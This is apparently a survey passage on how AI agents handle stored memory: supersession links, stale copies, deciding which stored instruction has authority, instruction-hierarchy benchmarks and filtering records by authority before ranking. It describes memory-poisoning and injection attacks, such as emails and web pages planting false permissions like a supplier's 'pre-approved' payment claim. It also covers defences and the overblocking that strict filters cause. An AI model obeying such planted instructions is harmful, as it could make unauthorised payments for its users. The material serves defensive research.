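Software can try to create supersession links when it saves a record. *TASK Memory* (2026) measures how much the links help by storing 100 facts, revising 50 of them and asking for the current values. With the open model Qwen3-8B and the simplest version of the system, accuracy on revised facts was 33.3% without links, 79.3% with automatic links and 86.0% with perfect links taken from the dataset. The model gave the old value 53.3% of the time without links and 8.7% of the time with automatic ones.

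To create the automatic links, the system first matched records by address, a key it uses to look them up, and the language model then judged whether one record replaced the other. The second check is essential because matching by address alone wrongly retired 47% of the records in a store with several facts about each subject. In an office store, the same mistake would retire the rule about enrolling devices because somebody had saved a newer record about the Wi-Fi.

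*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that uses a narrower match, based on named slots. Each fact belongs to a slot, such as "Wi-Fi password", and the system adds a "superseded by" link to an older fact when an active record fills the same slot. It ignores capitalization and spaces when it compares slot names. But if the agent saves the old password under "Wi-Fi password" and the notice under "network credentials", the system won't connect them.

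*MEMOIR* (2026) uses similarity to find candidate replacements. It considers a pair of records only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple detector finds signs of negation or contradiction. It then uses three prompts to have a model judge whether the newer record replaces the older one, and more than 60% of the verdicts must agree. This protects against retiring valid records. But a replacement worded very differently, such as a patch note that replaces a disclosure, may never reach the 0.85 threshold. The system would then have no link between the two records in the cases where similarity search is most likely to miss the replacement.

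*Supersede* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that rewrite their own limited memory during a conversation. These agents can read updates but fail to maintain them, and the failure gets worse as the conversation grows. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed this gap, but training narrowed it and nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on new cases.

### Outdated copies without a label

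An agent can also keep the old record and label it as no longer valid. Retrieving the old record is then useful, because the model can see from the label that it should not use it. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) examines how often a search retrieves such records. The paper calls a record *forbidding* if it is superseded, cancelled or expired and using it would make the answer wrong. An example is the plan for a Saturday hike that the user later cancelled.

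The researchers asked 661 questions about 40 invented users, using FR-Bank, a memory system they had built earlier, as the store. For 104 of the questions, the store held a record that forbade the action. An ordinary cosine similarity search returned that record in its top five results for 54 of the 104 questions, and in its top ten for 74.

Fetching by validity status, which adds the invalid records filed under the attribute the question concerns (such as "hiking preference"), did better. It reached 85 of the 104, with an average of about 5.5 records per question instead of 5. All of the improvement came from superseded records, which rose from 22 to 53 of 63. The method chose attributes from a list of names with superseded content, so it added nothing for cancelled plans or expired events.

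Returning only the newest record for each attribute found none of the 26 cancelled plans. This is a reason to be cautious about the principle that the newer record prevails, at least as a search rule.

The fetch depends on identifying which attribute a question is about. Mullick and Tüzün found that comparing the question with the attribute names by cosine similarity retrieved as many records forbidding an action as relying on a language model's judgment. In another test, they gave language models a summary of the store containing only counts and attribute names, and asked whether the store held an outdated record that mattered for a question. When the summary listed only a few superseded attributes, no model was reliably better than the name comparison. When it listed 60, the name comparison did much worse, and two of the five models clearly beat it.

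Retrieving the forbidding record more often did not clearly produce better answers. GPT-4.1 mini answered from the retrieved records, and software checked its answers for outdated values. With the top five records, the forbidding record was in view for 54 questions, and 9 of the answers (17%) were stale. With an ideal fetch that used the correct attribute every time, it was in view for 99 questions, and 17 of the answers (17%) were stale. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 35% with the top five records to 27% with the ideal fetch. The practical versions of the fetch had lower rates of 10% and 12% with GPT-4.1 mini, but they left some questions unanswered, so these rates cover different cases.

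The main cause was that the store often held the same outdated fact in two records, only one of which had a label. Of the 89 sets of results that the researchers could check, 35 contained an unlabelled record with the outdated value. With the ideal fetch, all 16 of GPT-4.1 mini's stale answers in the 89 cases came from those 35 sets. Telling the models to ignore labelled records made little difference because the misleading records were unlabelled.

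Mullick and Tüzün then used software to find the copies by matching their words against the reference answers. They labelled the copies and retested the models, with the user's name and the date added to the prompt. With the ideal fetch, GPT-4.1 mini's stale answers fell from 18 to 3 out of 99. An ordinary agent can't find the copies this way because it has no reference answers. Marking other records under the same attribute would miss most of them, since 187 of 272 outdated records in an audit were filed under a different attribute from their labelled counterpart.

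The results for answers are exploratory, because the software that flagged stale answers matches words and can flag an answer that mentions the old value without using it, and no person had checked its output. But the finding about copies matters in practice to anyone who corrects an agent. If a user's old refund limit appears in a rule, a summary and a note from last month, marking the rule as superseded leaves two records that still state the old limit.

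### Decisions several links away

Links can also lead to an instruction that never replaced anything. *Depth, Not Length*, by Varanasi, Dillon and colleagues, gives the example of a coding agent asked to add a CSV export to a reports page. The reports take their data from a database view. An earlier decision removed personal information from that view, and a privacy rule required that decision. The privacy rule governs the export, but it shares no words with "add a CSV export to the reports page". The agent can reach the rule by following three links from the reports page.

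Their system stores each decision with typed links, such as "constrains", "implements" and "supersedes". It starts from the record most similar to the task and follows up to three links. If each link leads to the right record with probability q, the chance of reaching a decision d links away is qᵈ. With q at 0.9, that is 73% for three links. The authors argue that the chance of finding the decision by similarity falls faster, because each link leads further from the task's wording. They tested only up to three links, which they acknowledge is too few to establish the shape of the decline.

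The researchers compared nine memory configurations, including BM25, dense retrieval, a hybrid and a reranker. When a current decision and its predecessor both resembled the query, the linked store ranked the current one higher 92.3% of the time. The similarity methods did so 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

All the methods searched the same records, but only the linked store used the links between them. One kind of link marks which decision supersedes which, so the comparison has the same weakness as Bacellar's. The researchers supplied the links in advance and did not test whether software could extract them from a project's history. When they removed the links, the share of governing decisions found fell from 100% to 42%.

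On real code, the linked store found 66.7% of the governing decisions, the most of any method, and 46.9% of its results complied with them. The paper expresses compliance as a product:

P(comply) = P(retrieve) × κ

Here κ is the probability that the agent follows a decision once it has retrieved it, and is unrelated to Bacellar's ratio. It was between 0.56 and 0.64 for the similarity methods and 0.703 for the linked store, so even with the linked store the agent ignored or violated about three in ten of the decisions it retrieved.

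The linked store belongs to Brief, the company that hosts the paper and employs two of its authors. Varanasi and colleagues describe the study as independent and the paper as a preliminary draft. They also report that the linked store performed only about as well as the others on their synthetic tasks, where they controlled the number of links. In the tests that isolated retrieval, each method searched once, using the original request. An agent that could search again might have found the database view first and then the privacy rule, so these tests may overstate the advantage of stored links.

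## How should an agent decide which stored instruction has authority?

A link from an old rule to its replacement shows which of the two is current, but an agent often has to choose between records that are all current. Suppose an office assistant has to pay a travel agency 6,000 dollars for flights. Its search returns four records, invented here:

- A company rule: "Payments above 5,000 dollars need a second approver."
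- A later note from the finance director: "Travel up to 8,000 dollars does not need a second approver."
- An email from the travel agency, the newest of the four: "Your flights are pre-approved. Please pay today."
- A preference that the user saved: "Pay invoices promptly."

Nobody has given a second approval, so the agent has to work out whether it needs one.

### Six tests of authority

*Standing* is whether the source may decide the matter. To judge this, the agent needs to know who supplied each record and what that source may decide. The travel agency has no standing, because a supplier can't approve its customer's payments. Standing varies by subject, so a single ranking of people can mislead. If the chief executive always came first, her old memo about paying suppliers quickly would override the approval rule, which she may never have meant to change.

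To test *scope*, the agent compares what an instruction covers with the details of the request. The company rule covers this payment because 6,000 is more than 5,000. If the agent used only this test, it would also accept the agency's email, which is about exactly these flights.

*Current validity* depends on when an instruction took effect, when it expires and whether anyone has cancelled or replaced it. A common shortcut is to trust the newest record, which here is the agency's email. Dates can also mislead when an agent rewrites its own notes, because a summary of last year's approval rules written today will have today's date but still give the old limit.

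One instruction is more *specific* than another if it covers only some of the other's cases, so the agent needs both scopes in a form it can compare. The director's note is more specific than the company rule if the agent compares only the cases where the note removes the need for a second approver. Those are travel payments above 5,000 dollars and up to 8,000, and the rule covers all of them. The note's full scope would fail the test because it includes a 3,000-dollar train booking, which the rule doesn't cover. Specificity is also easy to fake. The agency could make its email the most specific record in the store by including the invoice number, date and amount.

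The *kind of action* matters because a rule about making payments shouldn't stop the agent from looking up a fare. The agent needs to know the exact tool call it is about to make, since "sort out the flights" could lead to a payment or a lookup. It can also make mistakes if it treats all reading as harmless, because opening a link in an email looks like reading but may confirm a booking.

In an *explicit delegation*, someone who holds a power grants it to someone else. The agent needs to know who granted the power, to whom, over what and until when, and whether the grantor had it to give. In *AI Memory Needs an Authority Policy, Not Just More Context*, Self-Correcting Systems proposes that every temporary grant name its scope, its expiry and the records it outranks. In the developer's example, an incident file outranks the ordinary plan during a payment outage, until the incident closes.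 A delegation can mislead an agent into treating the power to make a decision as the decision itself. For example, a clause that lets the director exempt travel doesn't exempt these flights until the director writes the exemption.

The same post ranks records by type for the developer's own work. Live checks come first, followed by current source files, corrections, notes on the current state, active decisions, unresolved questions, summaries, preferences and old archives. The developer doesn't present this order as universal, and suggests that a coding agent should put test results first. However, the list mixes evidence with instructions. A live check showing that the invoice is unpaid doesn't authorise the payment. The list also doesn't rank the company rule against the director's note, since both are probably active decisions.

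Standing, scope, validity and kind of action work better as conditions that a record must meet. A record that fails any of them can't govern the payment, however well it meets the others. Specificity and date help the agent choose among the remaining records, and delegation can determine whether a record has standing.

### Higher, later and more specific rules

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for resolving conflicts between valid rules. A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific rule over a general one (*lex specialis*).

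The maxims can also conflict. Suppose that after the director's note, the company lowers its general limit to 4,000 dollars without mentioning travel. The later rule requires a second approver for the flights, but the more specific note still exempts them. Under the Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law, the more specific of two conflicting decrees prevails, and date matters only if they are equally specific or equally general. The travel exemption would survive on that approach.

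One argument for this order is that whoever wrote a specific rule has thought about the case, while whoever wrote a general rule may not have. But the company may have lowered the limit because it was worried about travel spending, and then the date would be the better guide.

Under the same canon, a later decree replaces an earlier one only where the two conflict. An agent should treat stored instructions the same way. The director's note, if valid, changes the company rule for some travel, but the rule still applies to everything else. If the agent marked the whole rule as superseded, it could buy $6,000 worth of laptops without a second approver.

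A higher-ranking rule usually prevails over a newer, lower-ranking one, so a new office rule doesn't override an older statute. Conflicts between a higher-ranking rule and a more specific one are harder to resolve. A city council normally can't create an exception to a national law by writing a more detailed rule, unless the national law gives it that power. The payment depends on whether the council has that power, which an agent can't determine from the maxims.

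### May the director make exceptions?

Two companies' assistants might hold the same four records. At the first company, the finance policy lets the director exempt types of spending in writing. The note is a valid exception and 6,000 dollars is within its limit, so the agent can pay. At the second, only the board may change approval limits, so the note has no effect, even though it is later and more specific. The agent therefore needs a second approver.

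A retriever that scores these four texts against the request will produce the same ranking at both companies, because its inputs are the same. If the agent follows the top record, it will act wrongly at one of them, either by paying without a required approval or by asking for an approval that nobody needs.

The deciding information is in a fifth record, which might read "The finance director may vary these limits by written notice." The request to pay for flights shares almost no words with that sentence, so the agent is more likely to find it with a second search, about the director's powers, after noticing that the note departs from the company rule.

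The agent can still use the agency's email and the user's preference. It could treat the claim "pre-approved" as a reason to check whether an approver has signed off, but only a record from the approver would count. The preference is about when to pay, so it doesn't conflict with the approval rule. The agent can act on it by requesting any missing approval today instead of next week.

### The instruction hierarchy

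Developers of language models have written general rules for a similar problem. A chat model's input consists of messages with different roles, including a system message from the developer, user messages and tool results. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, also from 2024, ranked the platform (OpenAI itself) first, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a clause that treats any instructions inside quoted text, attached files or tool outputs as information by default. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports two rules in the February 2025 version for conflicts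 within a level. Explicit instructions prevail over implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later instructions prevail over earlier ones. These rules resemble the legal maxims, but use explicitness instead of specificity.

An instruction from a lower source can still prevail if the higher source allows it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults. A user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them, but cannot override the limits on helping to make a bomb. The agent likewise has to determine whether the company's approval rule is a hard rule for the director or a default.

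OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 but left the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The revision adds guidance on memory. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

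Anthropic also names the parties whose instructions count for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment, mostly setting out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, although it keeps some absolute limits. Fixed ranks make a model's behavior easier to predict and check, but judgment may work better in cases that nobody foresaw. Under either approach, a company still has to tell the agent what its finance director may decide.

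### Do models follow the hierarchy?

*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6% of its conflicts with a user. When text in a tool result conflicted with what the user wanted, they resisted the text 69.6% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to stored records, which often reach the model as tool results.

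Scores varied widely between models and between types of conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the text in every tool conflict, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B, an open model, did so in only 5.4%. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tool results, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. The average was 63.4% when the system message had no warning about instructions in tool results, and 76.2% when it had a detailed warning.

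A benchmark like this can't show whether a model obeys the system message because it comes first, has its own role or reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these factors by keeping the text of the conflicting instructions fixed and changing how it reached the model. The study tested 14 open-weight models, most with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies. One of the five instruction sources was a saved memory note.

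Position had a large effect. When two conflicting lines shared a message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. That share was only 23% to 63% when the lines came in separate messages. This could matter a lot for retrieval, because software may paste search results into one message in order of relevance score. If the pattern holds for longer records, agents will often follow the closest match to the request because it comes first, regardless of which instruction has authority.

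The system role protected a policy much less than it should under the hierarchy. The Qwen 3 models followed a policy placed first in the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%, which fits their training to rank system messages above the rest. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the same policy less often in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. The system message also held the tool definitions, so the role itself may not be the cause.

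The researchers also gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lower number wins. Some models did well, but even with only two priority levels, none followed the order in 95% of usable replies. The test covers only open-weight models and mostly one-line instructions, so it doesn't show how the largest commercial models treat a real policy.

Models may also differ in how a message's role affects them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others the role made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity still indicated which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, though the researchers tried this on only four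 conflicts.

Official-sounding wording can influence a model more than the role of the message it appears in. Laddha and colleagues cite a study in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. In another study they cite, seven of eight models changed 45% to 88% of their correct trivia answers when a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. A model could likewise give too much weight to the travel agency's "pre-approved".

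### When rules and web pages arrive together

A memory store can erase the roles that the hierarchy depends on. If the agent searches its store with a tool, the company rule and a paragraph the agent once copied from a web page both come back as tool results. If the agent treats instructions in tool results only as information, it has no reason to obey either. If the developer instead loads retrieved records into the system message, the copied paragraph gets the same rank as the company rule.

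The role shows only how a record reached the model this time. The record's rank has to come from its *provenance*, its recorded origin. The software that saves a record needs to note who supplied it and when, and the software that retrieves it needs to pass that information to the model with the text. The developer can then write in the system message that records from the company's policy register count as instructions and that records from web pages are only evidence. This delegates the developer's authority to a defined group of records.

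An agent can't tell how much authority a record has from its text alone, since anyone can write "company policy" at the top of a web page. Even if the developer gives the model each record's source, the model may not respect it, as the test with priority numbers suggests. For a payment, the developer could add a check outside the model that blocks the transfer until it finds a valid approval or exemption.

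### When the tests tie or information is missing

If the agent can't establish whether the director may make exceptions, it can ask, take a more cautious action or refuse. Asking is worthwhile when its cost is lower than the expected cost of a mistake:

ask if p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent would act wrongly without asking, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong payment would cost the company $2,000 in cancellation fees. Asking takes $20 of staff time and brings a one-in-four chance that the fare rises by $400, so c is $120. The agent should ask if p is above 6%. For a $30 taxi with the same staff time and no risk of a higher fare, it should ask only if p is above 67%. The agent can't measure p precisely, so a developer might set a fixed limit on the amount it may pay without asking.

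The agent also has to ask someone who can answer the question. The user who wants the flights may not know what the director is allowed to do. The agent could instead ask the director to be the second approver for this payment. If the director is eligible, the payment would comply at either company, and the agent could leave the wider question for later. But an agent that asks too often may teach people to approve requests without reading them.

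A cautious action keeps the choice open. For example, the agent might reserve the flights without paying, if the airline allows it. The cautious action isn't always clear, though, since waiting could mean losing the seats, and with medication a delay could be dangerous.

Caution also blocks actions that would have been fine. Self-Correcting Systems tested three thresholds for deciding whether to use a record. The test covered 35 records in 12 scenarios and involved no language model. The strictest threshold handled 29 records correctly and wrongly restricted the other six. The developer concludes that strictness prevented false certainty but caused overblocking. But the loosest threshold handled all 35 records correctly, so there were no errors in these scenarios for a stricter threshold to prevent.

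Refusal makes sense when a rule forbids the action, or when nobody with the authority to approve it can reply in time. But refusing leaves the task undone, and the user may then pay another way, without any check. If the refusal names the missing approval, somebody can at least supply it. However, developers can't rely on models to refuse in a prescribed way. When McCauley and colleagues added a scripted refusal to an already strict system rule, average compliance with the full instruction fell from 93.2% to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%.

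Some ties in authority can be settled by date alone. If the same user saved a preference for aisle seats in March and for window seats in May, the agent can follow the later one and tell the user it did so.

The agent has to notice a conflict before it can do any of these things. Laddha and colleagues used a keyword search to check replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, and found that at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged. Developers may therefore need separate software that looks for conflicts before the model acts.

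After somebody answers, the agent should save the answer along with its limits. If the director approves one travel payment and the agent records "the director approves travel payments", the next search will return a permission that nobody gave.

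## Does it work to filter by authority before ranking?

An agent that has to pay for flights doesn't need to judge every record in its store, because search software can apply some tests of authority before the model reads anything. The software could add authority to each record's relevance score. It could also rank by relevance and then remove the records that fail a test, or remove those records first and rank the rest.

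### Why the order matters

Suppose the office store holds 1,000 records and each search returns five. The request is to pay a travel agency, and twenty emails from travel agencies match it better than the company rule about second approvers does, so the rule ranks 21st. None of the emails can authorise a payment, so an authority filter should remove all twenty.

If the software ranks the records before filtering them, it takes the top five, removes all five and returns nothing. If it filters first, the emails never enter the ranking and the company rule comes top.

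The rule is equally relevant whether the software filters before or after ranking. Filtering after ranking would also find it if the software examined 21 records instead of five, but a developer can't know in advance how many unsuitable records will outrank the right one. The software could instead work down the ranking until five records pass the filter. That gives the same result as filtering first, as long as a record's score doesn't depend on which other records are ranked. If the software returns nothing instead, the agent may conclude that no rule exists.

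Filtering first also leaves fewer vectors to compare with the query. But very large stores often use approximate indexes, which save time by comparing the query with only some of the vectors. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a paper on who may read an agent's records, cites research showing that filters break the assumptions behind these indexes' recall. For example, the filter might exclude all 200 nearby vectors that a search examines. A store of a few thousand records doesn't need such an index.

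The same paper cites an argument for checking permissions before any learned component handles the records. If an LLM reranks twenty candidates before the filter runs, it has already read the forbidden ones, and their text may affect how it orders the others.

### Adding authority to the score

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a simple formula for combining the two:

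score = α × trust + (1 − α) × relevance

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives trust more weight. Suppose the travel agency's email has a relevance of 0.95 and a trust of 0, while the company rule has a relevance of 0.4 and a trust of 1. With α at 0.3, the email scores 0.67 and the rule 0.58, so the email ranks first even though it has no authority.

The rule would rank first if α were above about 0.35, but a high α causes the opposite mistake. At α = 0.5, a company parking rule with a trust of 1 and a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.55, while a colleague's note of the invoice's due date, with a trust of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.65, scores 0.53. The agent then gets the parking rule when it needs the due date. Any fixed α will probably fail on some requests, because the gap in relevance varies between requests.

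Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, multiply the two instead:

score = relevance × trust

A record with no trust now scores zero, but one with low trust can still rank above a fully trusted one. If the email's trust were 0.3, it would score 0.29 and outrank a fully trusted rule with a relevance of 0.25.

MAP-Graph, a memory system for several agents that share a store, first removes every record that the requesting agent may not read, then ranks the rest by relevance times trust. The researchers argue that if permission were only a penalty in the score, a restricted record could still rank highly if it were similar enough to the query. Filtering by trust as well would discard evidence that is usable but somewhat less reliable.

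The trust value depends on where a record came from, including the records it summarises, so a harmless-looking summary of a malicious web page still gets a low value. When the agent proposes an action, the system checks the supporting records again. The highest trust value among them must reach 0.30 for an answer, 0.85 for a high-risk action and 0.60 for anything else. An email might therefore be trusted enough for the agent to tell the user a fare, but not to pay it.

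On 2,700 synthetic tasks, MAP-Graph succeeded in 95.0% but made exactly the right decision in only 72.7%, because some safe interventions counted as successes even when they weren't the ideal response. Without the permission filter, it completed more tasks but no longer stopped any of the unauthorised reads observed. The researchers ran each method once, and the benchmark supplied all the permission and trust labels. MAP-Graph also has no general way to mark one record as replacing another, so it would not retire the old Wi-Fi password when somebody saved the notice.

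Other systems also filter records before ranking them. *MemGuard* (2026) removes archived, barely relevant and unsafe records, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of relevance, verified quality, recency and other factors. Equal or random weights gave similar results, which suggests that the exact weights matter little once the filter has run.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a filter with even more criteria, including scope, expiry and supersession. Its designers planned to test whether the filter reduces harmful retrievals compared with similarity search alone, but did not run that comparison. The rate of harmful records was zero in every condition they ran, so the results don't show whether the filter helped.

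### Scoring the authority of web sources

Filtering by authority requires an authority rating for each record, and not every web page has one. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the authority of web sources. In one of its methods, a model receives a list of web addresses and scores each from 0 to 9 for credibility, professionalism, official certification and public recognition. It scores the whole list together to make the scores comparable. The trust-propagation system mentioned above instead estimates each document's trust from its relations to other documents. It also includes the trust scores in the prompt, so the model that writes the answer can take them into account.

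There is a good case for an authority score when the agent needs evidence, because it can cover sources that nobody has labelled and express degrees of reliability. If two sites disagree about an airline's cancellation fee, the airline's own site probably deserves more weight. But the other site may be the only one that covers an unusual ticket, and a strict filter might remove it.

The learned score is much less useful for deciding which instruction governs than for ranking evidence, because a credible source may have no authority to instruct the agent. In the earlier example, the finance director is equally credible at both companies, but only one lets her make exceptions.

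*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) gives a model a narrower job. After the search, the model reads the query, the recent conversation and all the retrieved records together, and describes each record by attributes such as its kind, its subject and the period it applies to. A fixed policy then uses those attributes to determine whether the answering model may see all of the record, part of it or none. Because the first model reads all the records at once, it could detect that the Wi-Fi notice conflicts with the old password. But it receives only what the search returned, so it can't recover a company rule that ranked 21st.

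### Scope, policy and validity

*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang et al.) combines three tests to determine whether a record is admissible. The scope test checks whether the record belongs to the right person or project, the policy test checks whether the rules permit its use for this purpose, and the validity test checks whether its state suits the question. Each test returns yes, no or unresolved. A single "no" makes the record inadmissible, three "yes" answers make it admissible, and any other combination leaves it unresolved.

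For example, the finance director wrote in a note that travel up to 8,000 dollars doesn't need a second approver. The note concerns the right company and hasn't expired. If the agent doesn't know whether the director may make exceptions, the policy test is unresolved, and so is the note's admissibility. If the note had expired last year, it would be inadmissible for this payment even if the director could make exceptions.

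The validity test depends on the question as well as the record:

| State of the record | "What is true now?" | "How did it change?" |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated or superseded | No | Yes |
| Unknown | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Excluding every superseded record from the search would therefore help a user who wants to connect a laptop, but not someone in IT who asks which passwords the office has used since January.

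The researchers treat unresolved records as uncertainty in their measurements. If a search returns ten records, two inadmissible and one unresolved, they report that between 20% and 30% are inadmissible. They recommend that an agent show that a case is unresolved instead of treating it as permission.

### Searching only the right person's records

To measure the effect of the scope test, Wang and colleagues used 3,767 queries from two public benchmarks, RHELM and MemOps. The store held 182,908 records from 87 people or profiles. One search covered everyone's records and another covered only those of the person the query concerned. Both used the same large encoder and returned 20 records:

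| Records searched | Average recall | Queries with at least 80% recall | Comparisons per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.432 | 23.7% | 90,122 |
| The right person's | 0.533 | 31.1% | 1,551 |
| Everyone's, then filter the top 500 | 0.531 | 31.1% | 90,122 |
| A random group of similar size | 0.061 | 2.4% | 1,540 |

Filtering by authority before ranking raised recall by 0.101 and cut similarity computations by 98.3%. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved. Filtering the top 500 results after ranking found nearly as many of the needed records but required all the original similarity computations. So filtering after ranking can work if it covers enough of the ranked results.

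The improvement in recall was partly guaranteed. The researchers assumed that every ownership label was correct, and all the needed records belonged to the right person, so removing other people's records could not worsen a needed record's rank. The study shows how large the benefit can be when the labels are right, and the random group shows that the benefit doesn't come just from searching fewer records. The researchers did this analysis after running the searches, though they didn't change the rankings.

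Combining search methods without filtering did not match the recall of filtered search. With 100 results from everyone's records, recall was 0.448 for BM25, 0.717 for dense retrieval and 0.691 for a hybrid of the two. Dense retrieval over only the right person's records reached 0.866.

Restricting the search by ownership removed other people's records but still left many inadmissible ones. To compare the restricted and unrestricted searches fairly, the researchers counted the records each had to return to reach 80% recall. With the restriction, the share of records belonging to the wrong person fell from 8.4% to zero, but the share that broke a policy rose slightly, from 9.4% to 10.1%. The share that was outdated or superseded changed little, from 1.9% to 1.7%.

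The policy figures are also unreliable, because the annotators barely agreed on prohibited records (alpha = 0.083). The researchers therefore treat these figures as a check against the benchmarks' own labels. Restricting the search still helped when they left the policy test out.

In another comparison, removing outdated and superseded records for every query lowered recall in the top 100 from 0.866 to 0.824 and the share of queries with at least 80% recall from 76.2% to 67.2%. A filter that removed them only for questions about the present, along with records that broke a policy, kept recall at 0.869.

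Better retrieval was associated with better answers. Across 1,523 cases, restricting the search raised answer accuracy by 0.053 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.066 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.068 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This comparison is observational because the restricted search both removed other people's records and found more of the needed ones, and either change could have improved the answers. A language model judged the answers, and a second model's verdicts mostly matched on a sample of 200.

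### Judging admissibility from the text

A model that could judge admissibility from the query and the record would save the work of creating labels. Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash could do this on 72 cases without stored labels.

Both models were poor at separating violations from permitted records. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.626 and Gemini 0.522 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At the settings the researchers had chosen in advance, GPT-5.6 Sol removed 23.2% of the violations and 5.9% of the records needed for the answers. Only 35% of the labelled records it removed were violations. Gemini removed 2.0% of the needed records but only 4.9% of the violations.

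The researchers then limited each model to removing at most 1% of the needed records. GPT-5.6 Sol met this limit only by removing nothing, and Gemini exceeded it at every setting they tried. A filter that used the benchmarks' labels kept all the needed records. But the benchmarks define violations by those same labels, so this isn't an independent test of whether the labels are right.

A stronger model might not solve the problem, because a record's text often doesn't show whether it is still valid or whether its author had the authority to write it.

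### How SAFE-Mem admits a record

*SAFE-Mem* bases its decisions on where a statement came from and what the agent wants to use it for. It divides statements into five kinds, in ascending order of how much they bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description is a report of what somebody said. An attribute is a fact about a person or thing, such as the city a user lives in. Preferences guide choices, rules apply whenever their condition holds, and permissions change what the agent may do or whom it may trust.

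Each source can establish statements only up to a certain kind. The user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission. Another person in a conversation can establish attributes, but only about themselves, and web pages, emails and documents can establish only descriptions. A statement's level is the lower of its own kind and the highest kind its source can establish:

level = min(kind, authority)

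The agent's language model reads each request and decides what level of statement would answer it and whom the request concerns. A record passes the filter if its own level is at least as high. For any level above description, the record's source must also have authority over the person concerned. The software then ranks only the records that pass.

The travel agency's claim that the flights are "pre-approved" is worded as a permission, but it came in an email, so its level is only a description. The agent can retrieve it when the user asks what the agency wrote. But a question about whether the payment needs a second approver must be answered from a permission or a rule, so the filter excludes the claim however closely it matches.

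A user can raise a statement's authority by asking the agent to remember it, but only up to the kind of statement the request names, so a request to remember a preference from a document can't turn it into a permission. The system also gives each new record the lowest authority of anything in the model's context when the model wrote it, so summarizing the agency's email doesn't make it an instruction.

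This design protects a user from outsiders, but it doesn't account for limits that a company sets on the user's powers. If the user saves "I don't need a second approver for travel", SAFE-Mem treats that as a valid permission, even at the company where only the board can change the limits. Because the finance director's note arrives by email, SAFE-Mem would treat it only as a description at both companies. To decide the payment correctly, the software would need a record of who may exempt whom, which SAFE-Mem's labels don't contain.

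After the search, the system looks for contradictions among retrieved statements with the same subject and relation. If one side has the highest authority, it stands and the system marks the other as contested. If the sides have equal authority, the system marks all the statements as contested and the agent reports the disagreement. The rule doesn't use dates, so a user's old preference for aisle seats and newer preference for window seats would both be marked as contested. The check covers only retrieved statements, and in the main tests the search returned four.

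Before the agent calls a tool, the software also checks each identifier in the call, such as an account number, that does not appear in the user's request. If the identifier occurs only in retrieved records whose level is too low, the software refuses the call. This would stop a payment to an account number that came only from a fraudulent email. It would also stop a payment to a genuine supplier whose account number came only from an email, unless the user had included the number in the request or asked the agent to remember it.

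### Testing SAFE-Mem

The main test used MPBench, a benchmark in which web pages, emails and documents try to plant false preferences, policies and permissions in an agent's store. The researchers put all 6,240 cases into one store and scored 2,999 attacks. They compared SAFE-Mem with several other defences, including A-MemGuard, which checks retrieved records against one another, and TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside content. The figures are percentages:

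| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Saved content recalled | Mere suggestions not adopted | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | None | 26.7 | 75.9 | 35.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | A-MemGuard | 13.1 | 70.3 | 42.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | TMA-NM | 2.7 | 9.6 | 94.7 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | SAFE-Mem | 2.6 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 49.8 | 79.5 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
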